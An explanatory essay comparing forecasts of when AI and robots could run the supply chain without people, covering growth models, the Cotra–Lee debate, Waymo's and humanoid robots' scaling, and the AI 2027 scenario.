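The argument also applies only to growth. If humans still did essential repairs, an industry 20 times its present size would stop soon after they left, so it would not have reached Cotra's threshold of adequacy.

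### Weak links

Some economists expect the remaining tasks to matter more. In the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of interdependent tasks, so the slowest ones, which they call weak links, hold back total output. In their accounts of American growth, machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

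Suppose a product takes 90 hours of machine time and ten hours of human work. If the machines double in speed, the total falls from 100 hours to 55, and output per hour rises by 82%. A second doubling raises it by another 69%, a third by 53% and a fourth by 36%. The gains shrink because the ten hours of human work make up a growing share of the total.

Jones and Tonetti tested this against history by freezing the set of automated tasks in their model while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Productivity growth fell sharply, so past growth depended on automating new tasks as well as on better machines.

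Binder answers that workers can move to the weak links, which is how he arrives at a 20-fold increase. The two models are compatible, because weak links can explain why growth stays modest while people still do many of the tasks, and Binder's model describes what happens once they do none. The disagreement is mostly about how long the transition between these stages would last, which neither model determines.

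### Diminishing returns, demand and regulation

A different criticism would apply even after full automation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that forecasts of explosive growth depend on a "knife-edge" assumption about returns to capital. If output is proportional to *K*^*α*, where *K* is the capital stock, growth is steady only when *α* is exactly 1. Growth eventually fades if *α* is slightly lower and accelerates without limit if it is higher.

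Apart from its corrections for mining, Binder's model has constant returns, so it is on this edge. Small departures from constant returns would rule out endless growth but hardly affect the first decade. If *α* were 0.95, growth would be only 11% slower after the capital stock had grown tenfold, and 29% slower after it had grown a thousandfold. If *α* were 0.8, the same increases would slow growth by 37% and 75%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, similarly criticises many objections based on physical limits for not calculating how much growth those limits would allow. It concludes that explosive growth is hard to rule out but far from certain.

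Demand could also run out. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Once the economy had the right mix of industries, and if output doubled every year, it would reach ten times today's level in about three and a half years. Ordinary consumption could therefore justify the first few doublings. Growth beyond that would need another purpose, such as an arms race, large projects in space or products that nobody can yet make.

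Governments might also forbid or delay the expansion. Binder thinks such limits would be unlikely to last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed it would soon be much richer. Competition would also favour reinvestment. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years.

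Slow investment alone would not hold growth back for long either. In a simpler version of Binder's transition model, putting 13% of American output into an automated sector each year doubles total output in about five years. With only 0.1% a year, doubling takes about twelve years, because the sector's own growth soon outweighs the original investment.

However, the claim that this could happen "almost anywhere" is doubtful while advanced chips depend on ASML's machines and fabs in a few countries. A small country that welcomed robots would still need chips and equipment from abroad, so an agreement among a handful of governments could slow its growth considerably. That leverage would weaken as other countries learned to make the equipment or found ways to use older chips.

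## Forecasts of when industry could run without people

Binder's growth rates apply once machines can do all the work, but his model doesn't predict when that will be. In 2026, Cotra and Lee debated when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning able to survive and grow without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

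Cotra's and Lee's forecasts differ more than their views on software do. Cotra quoted a post in which Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He expects most of the delay to come from making enough capable, cheap and durable robots.

### From automated research to automated production

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies her thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI research and to AI production, the whole supply chain behind AI systems. Her forecast begins with AI research, where she thinks today's AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks if they worked without people. She expects AI to reach adequacy there in the next couple of years and parity a couple of years after that. AI companies would then effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands, which could bring supremacy within another year.

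The resulting systems would probably need far less data than today's to learn new skills, including controlling robots, mining ore and making chips. Automating AI production would then "mainly" require using AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Lee thinks this last step could take decades.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. Adequacy cannot come after parity, and supremacy cannot come before it, so her median for adequacy in AI production must be mid-2032 or earlier, and her median for supremacy mid-2032 or later.

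These dates are hard to reconcile with the conversation, in which she gave a 50% chance of self-sufficiency within ten years. The definitions may explain part of the gap. Adequacy requires only some output without people, which an industry at parity can already produce, while a self-sufficient AI population has to be able to grow indefinitely.

The two and a half years between Cotra's medians probably overstate how long she expects the second step to take. If each of two steps takes one, two or six years with equal probability, each has a median of two years, but the two together have a median of seven, because a long delay in either one makes the total long. The median dates for finishing the first and second steps would then be five years apart, even though the second step has a median length of two years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra suggested that within a year or two of being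 able to beat the best experts at any remote work, AI might control enough robots to make more of itself. People would supply the physical labour to build the first of those robots.

The first step is open to doubt. METR measures the length of task that AI can complete half the time, mostly in software. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, explains that AI always completes about a third of tasks of this length, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle group, so a company would still need its staff. Coding is also a shrinking share of the work people do at AI companies.

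Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post, found a similar limit in his own tests. AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects, where they could write tests and keep improving the program until it passed. On a hard AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because they were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. Slow tests are an additional problem in industrial engineering, where testing gears or chip processes, for example, can take months instead of seconds.

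### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Lee bases his forecast on earlier robots that took longer to spread than he expected. Six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well enough that he wrote they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee suspects they were held back by thin profit margins and the need for repairs and human help, rather than by the lack of a major breakthrough.

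Lee expects humanoid robots to face the same two delays as driverless taxis, first in making the technology reliable and then in deploying it widely. He says Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. The technology now works, but the company still needs years to build up its fleet and obtain permits. Lee thinks humanoids are still in the first stage. Once a prototype has all the abilities of a person, he estimates that it would take another 10 to 20 years to make between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

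Waymo's recent growth supports Lee's first point better than his second. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every six or seven months, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Its fleet has grown more slowly, from about 3,000 cars in December 2025 to about 4,000 in October 2026, a pace that would double it in two years. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. To reach 20,000 by then, the fleet would have to double every six months.

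The choice of growth rate matters because Waymo is still small. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, or 260 million a week. At March's rate of about 170 rides per car per week, Waymo would need about 1.6 million cars to match that. This is almost 400 times its present fleet, or between eight and nine doublings. Growing that much would take a little over four years at the planned pace and about 17 years at the pace of the past ten months.

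Waymo's service also still depends on people. Stumpf notes that expansion will require more teleoperators, and San Francisco officials are concerned about stuck cars, which sometimes need help from the police or fire service. The number of cars also overstates the useful work they do. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, but Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

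Robotaxis are an imperfect guide to factory robots. They drive among the public and need official approval, whereas Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that the AI industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay that automation by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed. But Waymo could buy cars from an industry that already made millions of them, and no industry makes humanoid robots on that scale.

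In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an earlier exchange with Cotra published in Asterisk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives another reason for delay. He expects AI to learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks in real organisations. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still makes mistakes. A factory owner who has to pay for spoiled parts would have the same concern.

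### How many robots, and how many people

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate a trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs and output become predictable once manufacturers start to scale up, but cautioned that robots might wear out too soon to be worth buying.

The forecast date depends heavily on how many robots are needed. Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If output doubled every year after that and no robots wore out, the total would pass 5 million in 2032, 100 million at the end of 2036 and a billion in 2040. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which fits her dates. Reaching Lee's figure of 100 million to a billion would take 10 to 14 years even if today's humanoids were good enough, and he thinks they are far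 from good enough.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether thousands of human helpers could be enough, as Cotra suggests, or AI would need tens of millions. But Lee thinks AI could direct such people through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them affordably. His distant date for self-sufficiency is therefore compatible with AI directing most physical work much sooner. Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and thinks weaker milestones will matter more for policy.

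### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

Robots spread much faster in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). It describes a fictional race between the United States and China in which AI surpasses people at every task by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, both countries set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations. People do much of the early construction, following detailed instructions from AI through phones and augmented-reality glasses. They convert existing factories to make robots, which then help build better factories.

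By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. Without outside trade, the zones' economy would double in about a year, and trade with the rest of the world makes it grow faster. The estimate of the doubling time is based partly on the observation that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. This method is much cruder than Binder's calculation with input-output tables, but the two give similar figures.

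That rate, 12 million robots a year, is more than the 5–10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière considered plausible at the end of 2030, two years later. The scenario includes many kinds of robots, some easier to make than humanoids, and assumes that superintelligent AI designs them and manages the factories.

The group never treated 2027 as a firm date. According to a note it added in November 2025, 2027 had been its single most likely year for AI as capable as people, and its medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved his median for an automated coder, an AI that could take over a company's programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That revision concerns software, but it also bears on when robots could be mass-produced. In the scenario, AI almost matches the best research engineers in January 2027, so if the later steps kept their spacing,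 production of a million robots a month would slip to around 2030. The group's newer scenario doesn't update this forecast, because it is a wish list rather than a prediction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

### Different events under similar names

Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York whose moderator asked whether AI would probably be able to do everything humans can by 2030. About seven of the ten panellists said yes. Later, eight of the ten said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked about the apparent contradiction, some of them switched to a much weaker definition of AI that can do everything humans can, one that existing systems more or less meet.

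Forecasts can refer to at least three different events. The first is AI becoming able to do all remote computer work, which would still leave people to run the mines and repair the machines. The second is AI becoming able to do every task, including physical ones, even if there aren't yet enough robots to do them. The third is an entire supply chain running without people, which requires both the abilities and the equipment.

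In Greenblatt's forecasts, the range of work included can matter more than how completely AI does it. He gives a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and 26% for a stricter version in which dismissing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. Adding manufacturing, mining, construction and the ability to win wars moves his median for parity from early 2031 to late 2034.

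Expert surveys cover yet another event. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, draws on a 2023 survey in which the experts' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is harder than self-sufficiency in that an industry could survive with machines that did many things worse than people, but easier in that nobody needs to have built the factories and robots. The survey is also three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

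| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 (median) |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 (median) |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 (median) |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI production and war | Late 2034 (median) |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| Experts surveyed in 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 (50% chance) |
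| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | About 2076 (median) |

Different definitions cannot explain the whole range, because Cotra and Lee discussed the same event and still differ by about 40 years. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra traces a related dispute, over economic growth, to two ways of reading history. People who expect slow change point out that the richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for 100 to 150 years, and that neither electricity nor computers raised that rate. Those who expect fast change look back 10,000 years and see growth speeding up, from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC.

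Sceptics think enthusiasts always overlook practical obstacles, while enthusiasts think sceptics assume the obstacles will be decisive without calculating their effect. Lee reasons mostly as the sceptics do. His examples justify expecting a delay, but they don't show why it should be 50 years instead of 20, and he admits that its length is hard to estimate.

### Machines the size of cells

Cotra's forecast includes a second route that might need few large robots. AI systems far more intelligent than people could direct people and robots in laboratory experiments and invent tiny machines that copy themselves, which might be partly biological. In her Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra imagines that AI could eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

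Very small self-copying machines could avoid many of the supply problems of ordinary industry, since they would not need ball bearings, lithography machines or rare metals. Bacteria show that something very small can gather its own materials and reproduce, but they only make more bacteria. Nobody has built a self-copying machine that could also do the computing for an AI system or supply it with power.

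This route is highly speculative. Cotra gives no design or separate date for it, and says only that it is hard to put a very low upper limit on its probability. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* places manufacturing with atomic precision after robot factories, whereas Cotra thinks a biological technology could overtake the robots. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks the new technology could take decades to develop. The speed of development would depend partly on how long experiments take. GPT-5 and Ginkgo needed six months for six rounds of work on a protein mixture, a far simpler problem than designing a new kind of self-copying machine.

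### What would change their minds

Both said they would watch the number and quality of humanoid robots over the next two or three years. Cotra also wants to know how quickly robot hands are improving, and whether someone could build a great one today if profit didn't matter, for example with $100 million. She expects general-purpose robot software, such as Google DeepMind's, to become noticeably better at handling small changes in a robot's surroundings. If it stagnated, she would move her forecast for the robot route later.

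Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong.

Cotra and Lee would interpret the spread of specialised robots differently. Cotra would count any machine that took over more of the production of chips, power or robots as progress towards self-sufficiency. Fixed robots and driverless trucks would not persuade Lee if people still had to load and repair them. If robotics progressed rapidly but few of the robots were humanoid, that would suggest to him that the last 1% of the work still needed people.

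The rapid growth in humanoid robot shipments favours Cotra's view under Lee's test. But few of these robots have gone to factories or warehouses, and nobody yet knows how long they will last.
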